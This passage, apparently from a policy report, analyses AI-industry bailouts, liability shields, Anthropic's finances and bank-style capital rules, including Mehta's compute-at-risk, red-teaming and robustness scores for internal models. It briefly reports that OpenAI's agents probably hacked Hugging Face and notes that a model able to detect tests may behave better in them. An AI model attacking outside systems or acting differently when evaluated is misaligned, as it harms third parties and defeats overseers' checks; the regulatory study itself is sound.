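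How a cash rescue affects the developer's caution depends on whom it protects. The previous section's $2 billion precaution was worth about $4.3 billion a year to OpenAI's owners if they had $852 billion at stake. If they think there is a 75% chance that the state would preserve their shares after a disaster, the precaution is worth only about $1.1 billion a year to them, so they would skip it. A rescue that repays lenders but wipes out shareholders makes borrowing cheap without changing the owners' incentive to be careful.

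A liability shield would most weaken the incentives of rich developers, the ones with enough money for liability law to influence them. If the law capped damages at $50 billion, nothing would change for a developer that had only $50 billion, since bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. For a developer with $1 trillion, a precaution that would save $5 billion a year in expected damages without the cap would save only $0.25 billion with it.

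Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, say the government is already moving to protect AI developers from liability. They report that on November 12, 2026, the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. The White House presented this as an update to ageing rules, but they think the real purpose is to protect developers from claims over hacks like the one at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 found that the company's own agents had probably carried out that attack in July. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's article is an opinion piece that opposes the administration's AI policy. How much protection developers get will depend on the rules the agencies write.

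Disaster relief goes to victims, and no decent government would withhold it. It weakens a developer's incentive to prevent harm only if it replaces the victims' claims against the developer. If the government pays people who lost their homes and then sues the developer for the money, the developer owes as much as before. Relief can also make potential victims less careful. A power company that expects federal help after a cyberattack has less reason to pay for defences, just as a homeowner who expects flood relief has less reason to move uphill.

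The US government has sometimes promised help in writing, with mixed results in the cases Trout describes. It sells flood insurance directly but has struggled to charge premiums that match the risk. It also shares insurers' losses from terrorism, but charges them only after an attack and at a roughly flat rate. Trout cites evidence that this scheme created more moral hazard among insurers than similar schemes in other rich countries. Concern about charity hazard led the government to phase out its promise to cover nuclear operators' losses, leaving the industry to share more of the risk. Yet Trout also credits the nuclear and terrorism schemes with getting firms to buy more private insurance. Promising help in writing, with a limit and a price, may do less harm than letting everybody rely on an unwritten promise.

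Public anger would make some of these rescues harder. Trout warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole industry, and a government that wanted to save the company responsible would have to justify the rescue to the victims' families. Anger did not prevent the bank rescues of 2008, but much of it came after the money had been spent. After an AI accident, the victims would be in the news before anyone had voted on a rescue. A developer that failed because the stock market fell would have no such victims, so its investors have more reason to hope for a rescue.

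### OpenAI's backstop

In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a federal guarantee, or "backstop", could help the company finance its computing infrastructure. She withdrew the remark within hours, saying that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it got things wrong. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, said there would be no federal bailout.

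Altman had also told the economist Tyler Cowen a few weeks earlier that he thought the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He later said he meant disasters, such as someone using AI to attack critical infrastructure, not data-centre debts. Taken at his word, he rejects a cash rescue for OpenAI but expects the state to deal with a catastrophe. If OpenAI pays nothing in advance for that help, the arrangement is close to Trout's charity hazard. In 2024 Trout proposed that the government cover such losses and charge AI developers fees based on their risk.

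OpenAI has since offered the US government a 5% stake in the company, according to *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in Townhall. The piece asks whether a government would allow a business that it partly owns to fail. Taxpayers with a stake would at least share in the profits, but the Treasury would also lose money if regulators made OpenAI slow down.

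### The debts behind the boom

Investors have reason to wonder whether AI companies would be rescued, because these companies depend heavily on one another for money. A chip supplier may invest in a customer, which borrows more and spends the money on the supplier's chips. Horowitz reports in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that the IMF, in an analysis published in October 2026, counted 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt, tied to $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. He adds that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, has given guarantees that could cost it up to $118 billion.

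Horowitz opposes a bailout and thinks Washington is moving towards one, but one of his figures suggests that lenders are not counting on it. CoreWeave, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, owes about $50 billion. In November 2026 the price of insuring $10 million of its debt reached about $1.3 million a year (1,314 basis points). If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, that price implies roughly a 22% chance of default each year. People who were sure that the government would pay CoreWeave's debts would not spend that much to insure them. But CoreWeave rents out computing power and does not train frontier models, so its lenders may think that the government could let it fail.

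Anthropic has published much more about its finances, because it went public in November 2026. Reuters saw a confidential draft of its prospectus in September. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), the draft showed that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80% of this either could not be cancelled or was owed even if Anthropic did not use the capacity. The public version of October 26 leaves out the total. MarketWatch estimated it at up to $807 billion, including spending that Anthropic may never have to make.

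| Anthropic's finances | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Planned spending over a decade, September draft | at least 518 |
| The 80% it could not avoid | about 414 |
| Cash and short-term investments, June 30, 2026 | 131.7 |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 16.3 |
| Operating loss, first half of 2026 | 0.7 |
| Net loss, first half of 2026 | 80.7 |

Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* explains that most of Anthropic's net loss is an accounting adjustment linked to financing agreements. As the company's estimated value rose, so did the recorded cost of shares it might owe to investors. It made a small operating profit in the second quarter, a quick improvement from 2025. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that in 2025 the company had an operating loss of more than $8 billion and got nearly a quarter of its revenue from two customers.

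The commitments are a more serious worry. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by more than half to cover those five contracts alone. thezvi is not worried, and points out that the company has spent very little of the money it has raised. The company also grew by 45% in a quarter he considers disappointing.

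Anthropic therefore has large fixed obligations, as a bank does, but its suppliers can't all demand their money immediately. It is solvent and has time before the bills come due. The danger is that its growth will slow around then. If its rivals have made similar commitments that depend on growth, a government might face several requests for help at once.

### Promises not to pay

Some members of Congress already want to rule out a bailout of AI companies. On October 29, 2026, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced House Resolution 1642 with 11 other Democrats. The sponsors want insolvent AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, without emergency lending or capital injections, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). They would spend federal money on jobs, unemployment insurance and other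 support for people hurt by a crash. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, was among the groups that endorsed the resolution.

The Democrats won control of Congress five days later, and Manríquez (2026) argues in *'Let Them Fail'* that this made the resolution more a sign of what Congress might do than a protest. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution for the Senate. The idea also has supporters on the right, who argue that investors will examine a company's value more carefully if nobody is going to rescue it.

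The House resolution would not be binding even if it passed, and it contains a promise that could lead to the kind of rescue it opposes. Its sponsors want the government to protect people whose pensions would suffer in a crash. Common Dreams cites a JPMorgan estimate that companies linked to AI make up nearly half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies in which many pension funds invest. Congress could compensate pensioners directly, but in the middle of a crash, propping up the companies might look quicker.

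### Was Nvidia bailed out?

Less than a month after the resolution, the Trump administration intervened at Nvidia. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, had resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Common Dreams reports that Nvidia lost $1.5 trillion of market value afterward. The board turned down Huang's offer to return. President Trump then pressed the directors to take him back, and on November 23 they did, saying they had "received input from senior levels of the United States government". The shares rose 31% that day, restoring $952 billion of the company's market value.

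Trump openly acknowledged his part in it, telling CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted to do", according to *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump* (Boyle, Green and Trentmann). *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) quotes a source as saying that "Jensen is too big to fail", but its sources also gave reasons that had little to do with the economy. Huang's allies had tried to convince Trump that government insiders were working against Huang, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance valued Huang's support for openly available AI models. A senior official said that the intelligence had never established that Huang was compromised. Trump also owned Nvidia shares and gained up to $15 million when their price rose.

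Robert Reich, a former labor secretary, said that Huang and Nvidia had "officially been deemed too big to fail", and an Axios reporter called the intervention a de facto bailout of the AI industry. *Chips too big to fail*, a column in The Korea Times (2026), points out that the government spent no money, unlike in 2008. It argues that this makes the episode more dangerous, because the president could impose his will at no apparent cost.

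This was not a bailout in the usual sense. Omarova describes bailouts as public money for private firms on the brink of collapse, and Nvidia was neither insolvent nor short of cash. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer describe a broader category, the covert bailout, in which a government helps struggling businesses by loosening rules or protecting them from competition. Even this category fits poorly, because Nvidia's trouble was its share price.

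Investors saw a president override a board's decision about who should run Nvidia while its shares were falling, but they did not see him repay a lender. Because Nvidia is a supplier, the case is also only indirect evidence of what he would do for developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It supports the idea that the government will try to keep AI share prices up, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a bankrupt developer's creditors would get their money back.

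The Hindustan Times column *Jensen Huang’s bail-out will not be the AI boom’s last* argues that a bank that expects rescue should take more risk, but a technology boss who might need one should make himself indispensable. He could do so by running the company well, or by refusing to plan for a successor and leaving important deals to informal understandings with friends. Either way, his departure would destroy so much value that nobody would dare to allow it.

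### From cheap money to catastrophe

The expectation of rescue probably has little to do with the worst AI risks, mainly because a rescue protects only investors' money. An executive may expect the Treasury to repay his lenders, but he has no reason to think it could undo the deaths caused by an epidemic, which might include his own. If he is careless about such a risk, it is probably because he thinks the risk is small or fears losing a race to competitors, and a credible promise never to bail him out would not change his mind.

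An expected rescue still matters because developers need enormous sums to build more powerful systems, and lenders charge less interest if they expect a rescue. If a developer borrowed $100 billion at 6% instead of 10% because lenders expected help, it would save $4 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of its $8.9 billion of computing in the first half of 2026 for training, research and its own internal work. At that rate, $4 billion would pay for about four months of this computing. Even if nobody wants a catastrophe, cheaper borrowing lets the developer reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which leaves everyone else less time to work out how to control them.

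Both arguments can be right, because one is about an executive's attitude to disaster and the other is about how fast he can afford to go. The size of the second effect is unknown. CoreWeave's borrowing costs suggest that at least some lenders to the industry expect no rescue, and Anthropic raised most of its money from investors who bought shares or the right to receive them. Cheap funding could sometimes reduce risk, because a developer that can pay its bills is under less pressure to release a model early.

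Being too big to fail can also lead to catastrophe more directly, by weakening regulation. A government that needs AI shares to stay high may be as reluctant to make a developer stop training a dangerous model as James Lockhart was to restrain Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The *Hindustan Times* column asks what would happen to AI companies' elaborate governance arrangements if an AI system went rogue, given that a fall in the market was enough to override Nvidia's board. Huang's case had nothing to do with a dangerous model, so it shows only that the White House was willing to overrule directors. But a board that halted its best product for safety reasons would probably cause a similar fall in the share price.

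A ban on bailouts would do little about this. A draft of the House resolution (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would reject "exceptional regulatory support" as well as money, but only for firms facing insolvency or financial collapse. It would not cover a developer that won lenient safety rules while making record profits.

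## Capital requirements and what could replace them for AI

If a government can't convince creditors that it will let a large bank fail, it can still use capital requirements to make the bank's owners risk more of their own money before anyone else loses any. Several writers have looked for something that could do the same for AI developers.

### Two jobs for the same money

Capital absorbs losses and gives owners a reason to avoid them. The toy bank's owners had only 5 to lose, so they wanted a gamble that was equally likely to add 10 to the bank's assets or take away 15. More capital would have covered more of the possible loss and changed their minds.

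| Capital | Owners' average gain or loss | Creditors' loss if the gamble fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | −2.5 | 0 |

With 10 at stake the owners are indifferent, and with 15 they turn the gamble down.

Bank owners usually prefer their bank to have less capital. A profit of $1 million is a 20% return on a stake of $5 million but a 10% return on a stake of $10 million, so banks have a reason to look for ways to reduce their capital requirements.

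A bank's capital both absorbs losses and gives the owners a reason to avoid them, because every loss is a sum of money and the owners bear it first. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than a developer's owners have, and much of the harm would not be financial. A substitute for capital might therefore do only one of these jobs. A substitute that did neither could still be worth having if it made an accident less likely.

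### How risk weights work

Suppose regulators required capital equal to a fixed share of a bank's assets. The bank could then swap safe loans for risky ones that paid more interest, and it would need no extra capital. To prevent this, regulators multiply each asset by a risk weight and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. For a bank with 100 of home loans at a weight of 50% and 100 of business loans at a weight of 100%, the sum is:

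(100 × 50%) + (100 × 100%) = 150

If the requirement is 8%, the bank needs 12 of capital. If it replaces the home loans with more business loans, its risk-weighted assets rise to 200 and it needs 16.

Regulators choose the weights and sometimes change them. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) includes a plan to cut the weight on corporate loans from 100% to 95% for all but the largest US banks. In the example, that would lower the requirement from 12 to 11.6 without making any borrower more likely to repay.

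The most important banks also have to meet a surcharge, which depends on how much damage the bank's failure would do to everyone else. Risk weights, by contrast, depend on how likely a bank's assets are to lose value. A surcharge of 2% would add 3 to the example bank's requirement of 12. Regulators calculate the surcharge from indicators such as how much a bank relies on short-term funding from large lenders, who can withdraw it quickly in a panic.

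If regulators measure these indicators only at the end of the year, a bank can lower them in December and let them rise again in January. The Federal Reserve therefore wants to use averages over the year for some of them. It also wants to set the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, crossing a boundary would then raise its capital requirement by $1 billion instead of $5 billion, so the bank would have less reason to stay just below it.

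Banks also lobby over the formula. In *Clash of titans*, Volkova (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America objected to a change in how the surcharge counts short-term funding, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. The present formula divides that funding by risk-weighted assets, which favours banks with a lot of them. Any formula for AI developers would also favour some developers over others.

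### How banks lowered their own weights

Before 2008, regulators in many countries had begun to let large banks measure some of their risks with their own models. This was reasonable, since a bank knows more about its loans than an official does. But *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that banks can shrink their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions. If a bank estimates mortgage defaults from years when house prices were rising, its estimate will be very low. If that lowers the risk weight on 100 of loans from 100% to 60%, the bank needs 4.8 of capital instead of 8 for the same loans.

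Value-at-risk, the usual measure of trading risk, left another loophole. It is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, say 1% of the time. Suppose a position earns a fee of 1 in most years but has a 0.5% chance each year of losing 100. Its value-at-risk at the 1% level is zero, because the loss is too rare to count. AIG's swaps had roughly this pattern of gains and losses. The Federal Reserve's plan would replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. For this position, the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes is about 50.

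Banks also moved assets off their books. Mendonca and Baily (2026) recall that before 2008 separate companies hid much of the financial system's borrowing. If the example bank sells its business loans to such a company, its risk-weighted assets fall from 150 to 50 and its capital requirement falls from 12 to 4. The bank still bears the risk if it has promised to take back loans that go bad.

Regulators responded to the abuse of models by introducing the output floor. A bank may use its own model, but its risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard weights would give. Suppose the example bank uses its model and calculates risk-weighted assets of 90.

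| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 150 | 12 |
| Bank's own model | 90 | 7.2 |
| Output floor (72.5% of 150) | 108.75 | 8.7 |

The bank has to use 108.75. Its model still reduces its required capital by 3.3, but without the floor the reduction would have been 4.8. One drawback of the floor is that a bank that honestly estimates its risk as low can take on riskier loans without needing more capital. It can do this until its model's figure reaches 108.75, as long as the standard weights treat the new loans like the old ones.

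### Where Basel III stands

The output floor is part of Basel III, the standards the Basel Committee drew up after the crisis and completed in 2017. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the floor was in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, reported that the new rules for trading risk were in effect in only about 40%. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reports that only about a third of members had put every revised standard into effect by September 30, 2025.

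The United States is still writing its version, after regulators proposed one in 2023 but never finished it. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* reports that critics expected the 2023 proposal to make loans more expensive and US banks less competitive with foreign rivals, while supporters thought it crucial for financial stability. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that the 2023 proposal would have raised large banks' requirements by up to 20%, whereas a new proposal from March 2026 would cut them by about 5%. The Federal Reserve approved the new proposal six to one, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, told Congress that she expected to complete the rules before the end of the year.

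According to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026), the US plan would stop large banks from using their own models for loans but would let them keep models for trading, without an output floor. This is stricter than Basel III for loans, because banks could not use biased models of their own, but looser for trading.

Europe has also loosened its rules. Most of Basel III has applied in the European Union since January 2025, with temporary relief for banks. In June 2026 the European Commission postponed the trading rules for three years to see what the United States and Britain would do, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) compares the EU's options for changing the floor and finds that making the temporary relief permanent would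 reduce banks' capital requirements the most by 2033.

Governments finished designing the floor nine years ago, and some are still waiting for each other before applying it in full. Mehta observes that AI capabilities change over weeks or a few quarters, so a standard that took this long would apply to systems developers no longer used.

### A reserve out of revenue

Applied literally to AI, a capital requirement would make developers hold money in proportion to the danger of their models. A 2026 proposal bases the amount on token revenue, which is what customers pay for the text a model reads and writes.

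| Type of model | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|
| Narrow model, with more than 80% of its outputs formally proven to meet a specification | 1% to 3% |
| General frontier model that has passed standard evaluations and outside testing | 5% to 10% |
| Highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20% to 35% or more |

At the 35% rate, a developer with $60 billion of token revenue, a little below Anthropic's recent pace for all its revenue, would have to hold $21 billion. That is about 2% of the cost of the $1 trillion accident in the earlier example. In smaller accidents, it would still give victims money that they probably couldn't get from an insurer. The law would have to put victims' claims ahead of those of the developer's lenders.

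The reserve would do much less to make owners careful. Bank capital comes from the owners and is at risk wherever the bank has invested it. A reserve consists of assets set aside, and a developer may already own enough of them. Anthropic could label $21 billion of its $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments a reserve without putting any more of its owners' money at stake. In the earlier example, the owners of the $50 billion developer would need $400 billion at stake for the $2 billion precaution to be worth its cost to them. Even if they put in $21 billion of new money, they would be far short of that.

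The tiers themselves give the developer an incentive to seek a lower rate. Moving from the 35% rate to the 10% rate would free $15 billion. If the developer could earn 4 percentage points more on that money elsewhere, the move would be worth $0.6 billion a year, and the developer would pay up to that much for anything that moved it down a tier. Whether this spending made the public safer would depend on how well the tiers tracked the danger.

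Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A developer that doubled its prices would have to double its reserve, while one that gave its model away would need none. Mehta notes that developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and internal use brings in no token revenue.

Regulators could charge developers a fee based on risk instead of requiring a reserve, because a developer could meet a reserve requirement by relabelling cash it already had. So even if money is the most practical tool regulators have against the worst harms, which aren't financial, that doesn't justify choosing a reserve over a fee.

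### Spending on safety research

A regulator could also require developers to spend the money before anything goes wrong. In an early version of this idea, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) compare it to the Basel rules, which make large banks hold capital in proportion to their risks. They suggest that regulators could require "proportional investments in safety research" from the developers of frontier models. They don't specify a percentage or what it should be a percentage of.

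This spending can make an accident less likely, but it serves neither purpose of capital. Money a developer has spent on researchers can't compensate anyone, and the owners have no more to lose in an accident than before. The spending does address two problems that capital does not.

Each developer waits for its rivals to pay for research that they can all copy. If five developers each had annual revenue of $60 billion and had to spend 4% of it on research, they would together spend $12 billion a year, enough for the $10 billion of shared research in the earlier example.

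The other problem is that developers are racing each other, which Vipra and Korinek warn can lead them to skimp on safety research. If they all have to spend the same share on it, none can gain an advantage by spending less.

The weak point of requiring developers to spend money on safety is deciding which spending counts. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but it also improves the product, so the developer would probably have paid for it anyway. Each developer would have a reason to label as much of its ordinary work "safety" as it could, much as banks had a reason to call their loans safe. A regulator could instead collect the money and choose the projects itself, but it would need enough expertise to choose well.

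### Spare capacity instead of money

Mendonca and Baily worry instead that banks and other financial firms rely on a few AI providers. They cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88% of the market for language models sold to businesses. They accept that none of the post-2008 tools carries over directly to AI. In place of capital, they propose requiring important providers to demonstrate redundancy (the ability to switch to backup systems) and "genuine substitutability" (customers could use another provider instead). They would also limit how much a financial firm could depend on one provider.

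Spare capacity protects a service's customers much as capital protects a bank's creditors. Suppose three providers each handle 100 units of work, and one of them shuts down. If the other two can each take on another 50, customers will hardly notice. Keeping that much hardware idle is expensive, so providers wouldn't do it voluntarily.

It could also indirectly make owners more careful. As the previous section described, a firm or its chief executive can gain protection by becoming hard to replace. If customers can move to a rival in a day, the government has less reason to rescue the provider, so its investors have more to fear from its failure.

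None of this would help people made ill by an engineered epidemic, and Mendonca and Baily don't claim that it would. It might still reduce the danger from a model that its operators were losing control of. An official would be less hesitant to switch off such a model if the hospitals and banks that depended on it had a working substitute without the same fault.

### Mehta's buffers

Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research, gives the most detailed AI counterpart to Basel III. He applies it to models that developers use internally for research, testing and production work, because he considers this one of the least regulated parts of the industry. His "buffers" are restrictions and extra checks rather than money. He proposes three scores, and a deployment that scores badly gets tighter network isolation, less access to tools, slower expansion and more independent testing.

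**Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR)** estimates how much damage a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R range from 0 to 1, with 1 set by the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry so far.

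**Cumulative red-team hours (CRTH)** measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. For each group of testers, Mehta multiplies the hours worked, h, by a weight for independence, ι, and a weight for access, α, and then adds up the results:

CRTH = sum of (h × ι × α)

Testers who can examine the model's internals get an access weight of 1, and those who can only send it ordinary queries get 0.2.

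**The alignment robustness score (ARS)** runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure or in unfamiliar situations. Mehta doesn't give a formula for combining these results into a single score.

If a model is completely sealed off, R is zero, and so is its ECAR, however capable it is. Because a developer can connect a sealed model to other systems very quickly, Mehta sets a small minimum R for highly capable models. US banks and regulators are having a similar argument. Portfolio reports that the banks want to change a planned rule that would make them hold capital against 10% of unused credit lines that they can cancel at any time. Regulators answer that the banks might not cancel them in a crisis. A developer that promises to disconnect its model if anything goes wrong might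 likewise fail to do so.

As a counterpart to the surcharge, Mehta also proposes that a regulator designate certain developers as systemically important AI institutions, based on their capabilities, their share of computing power and how many other systems depend on them. These developers' requirements would rise with the overall size of their operations as well as with the scores of their individual models. He gives no scale for the increase, so it isn't yet possible to say how much stricter the rules would be.

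### A worked example

Mehta applies the scores to a hypothetical Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a designated developer. Model X has broad access to tools and can work on long tasks. It can't deploy code by itself, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the developer's products. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Input to ECAR | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| C, training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | none given |
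| A, autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| R, reach | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 |

The best estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But Mehta uses the top of each range, so that a developer gains nothing by hiding information:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it only because of the uncertainty. Mehta attributes this to the developer's partial disclosure of the model's tools, which widens the range for autonomy (A). But even if everyone agreed that A was exactly 0.70, the result would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, so the developer would also have to narrow the range for reach to leave the strictest tier.

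He then counts the hours of testing.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A model in the strictest tier needs 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X falls 412 short. Its robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75, because it refuses harmful requests reliably in simple tests but less reliably on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The developer must tighten the model's network isolation and stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit is done. The developer also may not add users or tools, and must arrange more independent testing.

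These controls can't absorb losses by paying victims, but they can limit losses, because a model that can't reach other systems can do less damage. They may also do more than a reserve to make owners careful. A delay costs the developer money immediately, whether or not the developer could pay for a catastrophe, and good test results end the delay.

That gives developers a reason to improve their scores, and some ways of doing so would be useful. If Model X's developer gave the national institute full access to the model's internals, the institute's 80 hours would count in full, and another 364 hours from the institute would close the gap. But the developer could also close it with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, or roughly eight months of work by one person. Mehta wants to discount hours that repeat earlier work, which would make it harder for the developer to close the gap this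 way.

ECAR has a less obvious loophole. Since A is measured against the most autonomous system in the industry, a rival can lower Model X's score by releasing something more autonomous. If the new system halved Model X's rating for autonomy, the cautious estimate would fall from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and Model X would leave the strictest tier without becoming safer. Mehta thinks it is appropriate for the scale to move with the industry. A fixed scale seems better for a danger that depends on what a model can do to people, unless the regulator lowers the thresholds each time the scale moves.

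### Can anyone check the scores?

Mehta expects developers to game the scores, and he borrows his main defences from Basel III. Assessors would use standard tables to rate autonomy and reach, and these tables would also set a floor for developers' own estimates. Developers would publish both the table-based figure and their own so that outsiders could see any gap, and auditors could penalise false reports.

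The floor works in banking partly because regulators can set the standard weights using long records of which loans defaulted. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems causing catastrophes, so a standard table would stop developers from choosing their own numbers but could still contain the wrong ones.

Mehta raises a broader form of this objection himself. An AI developer's balance sheet records its finances but not the danger of its models, so an auditor has nothing to reconcile the scores with. No market continually reprices that danger the way lenders reprice a bank's risk. He concedes that a critic could call his metrics estimates built on estimates, which import "the appearance of rigour" from banking and give false assurance. He replies that he is copying what the Basel rules do, not their exact form, and that the scores are provisional and meant to be calibrated or disproved in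 pilot exercises. He argues that even a rough estimate makes developers document their reasoning and lets outsiders review it.

A capital figure has a clear meaning, though it doesn't guarantee that a bank is sound, as Lehman's last balance sheet showed. If a bank really has 12 of capital, it can lose 12 before its creditors lose anything. A robustness score of 0.75 doesn't mean that a model will fail one time in four, and it doesn't measure how bad the failure would be. A model that can detect a test may also behave better in it than in use.

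Mehta's planned exercises would simulate events such as an insider stealing a model or an attack on the training process, and measure how quickly people sorted the reports, applied fixes and removed the intruder. They would be a good test of emergency response, but would not show whether a model that scores 0.75 is safer than one that scores 0.62. To find that out, regulators would have to compare many models' scores with the incidents those models later caused, and even a long record of small incidents might reveal little about a very large one. Until someone has made that comparison, a good score is only weak evidence that a model is safe to use, though a bad score is still a sensible reason to hold it back.

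## Stress tests and AI evaluations

A capital ratio measures how much a bank can lose. To estimate how much it would lose in a bad year, supervisors use a stress test, which calculates whether the bank would stay solvent in a specified bad scenario. The closest equivalent in AI is an evaluation, which tests what a system can do or how it behaves and helps people judge whether it is safe to train the system further or release it.

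### One bank, one bad scenario

The Federal Reserve stress-tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). The Fed begins by writing a scenario. RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) reports that in the 2026 scenario, used to test 32 banks, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, commercial property prices fall by 39% and financial markets are in turmoil.

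The Federal Reserve then runs its own models on each bank's loans and investments. The bank in the previous section has 100 of home loans, 100 of business loans and risk-weighted assets of 150. Suppose it has capital of 15, or 10% of its risk-weighted assets.

| Projected over the scenario | Amount |
|---|---|
| Home loans: 5% default, and the bank loses 40% of each | 2 |
| Business loans: 12% default, and the bank loses 50% of each | 6 |
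| Total losses | 8 |
| Income the bank earns in the meantime | 3.5 |
| Fall in capital | 4.5 |

Capital drops to 10.5, or 7% of risk-weighted assets, so the bank survives. The drop of 3 percentage points then helps set its capital requirement. The Federal Reserve adds a year of planned dividends, say 0.5 points, and calls the total of 3.5% the bank's stress capital buffer. On top of the basic minimum of 4.5%, that makes a requirement of 8%, or 12 of capital. The bank has 3 to spare. If its capital later fell below 12, the rules would restrict its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. (The largest banks also have to meet the surcharge described earlier.)

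The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the Federal Reserve expected 18% of the business loans to default instead of 12%, capital would fall by 7.5 and the requirement would rise to 10%, or 15. The bank would have no capital to spare, even though its loans hadn't changed.

### The 2009 test

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner announced a stress test of the 19 largest US banks. Investors did not know which banks were hiding fatal losses. The results, which the Federal Reserve published in May, projected losses of about $600 billion by the end of 2010 under the test's adverse scenario. Ten of the banks needed a total of about $75 billion in additional capital, including $34 billion for Bank of America.

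Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, checked whether investors had learned anything from the stress test. They compared the change in each bank's share price around the announcements with the change predicted from the whole market's movement. Investors had already mostly worked out which banks were short of capital, but not how large the shortfalls were. Shares in banks with larger shortfalls than expected did worse.

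The test worked partly because the government had a plan for the banks that did badly. Frame, Gerardi and Willen point out in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that a bank that could not raise the missing capital from investors could get it from the Treasury. Without that offer, announcing that a bank was $34 billion short of capital might have started a run on it. European regulators ran their own tests in the following years and passed some banks that failed soon afterwards.

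The 2009 stress test is good evidence that, during a crisis, a supervisor can tell investors something they don't know about banks. Predicting a crisis is harder, and the United States had tried to use a stress test for that before 2009.

### The tests that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) and told it to base a capital requirement for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to write the rule, which came into force in 2002. Every quarter, each company had to show that it had enough capital to survive ten years of stress from mortgage defaults and interest rates, plus 30% more for management and operations risk. Experts called the test state of the art. In a paper that Fannie Mae published, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors wrote that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting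 the standard was "effectively zero".

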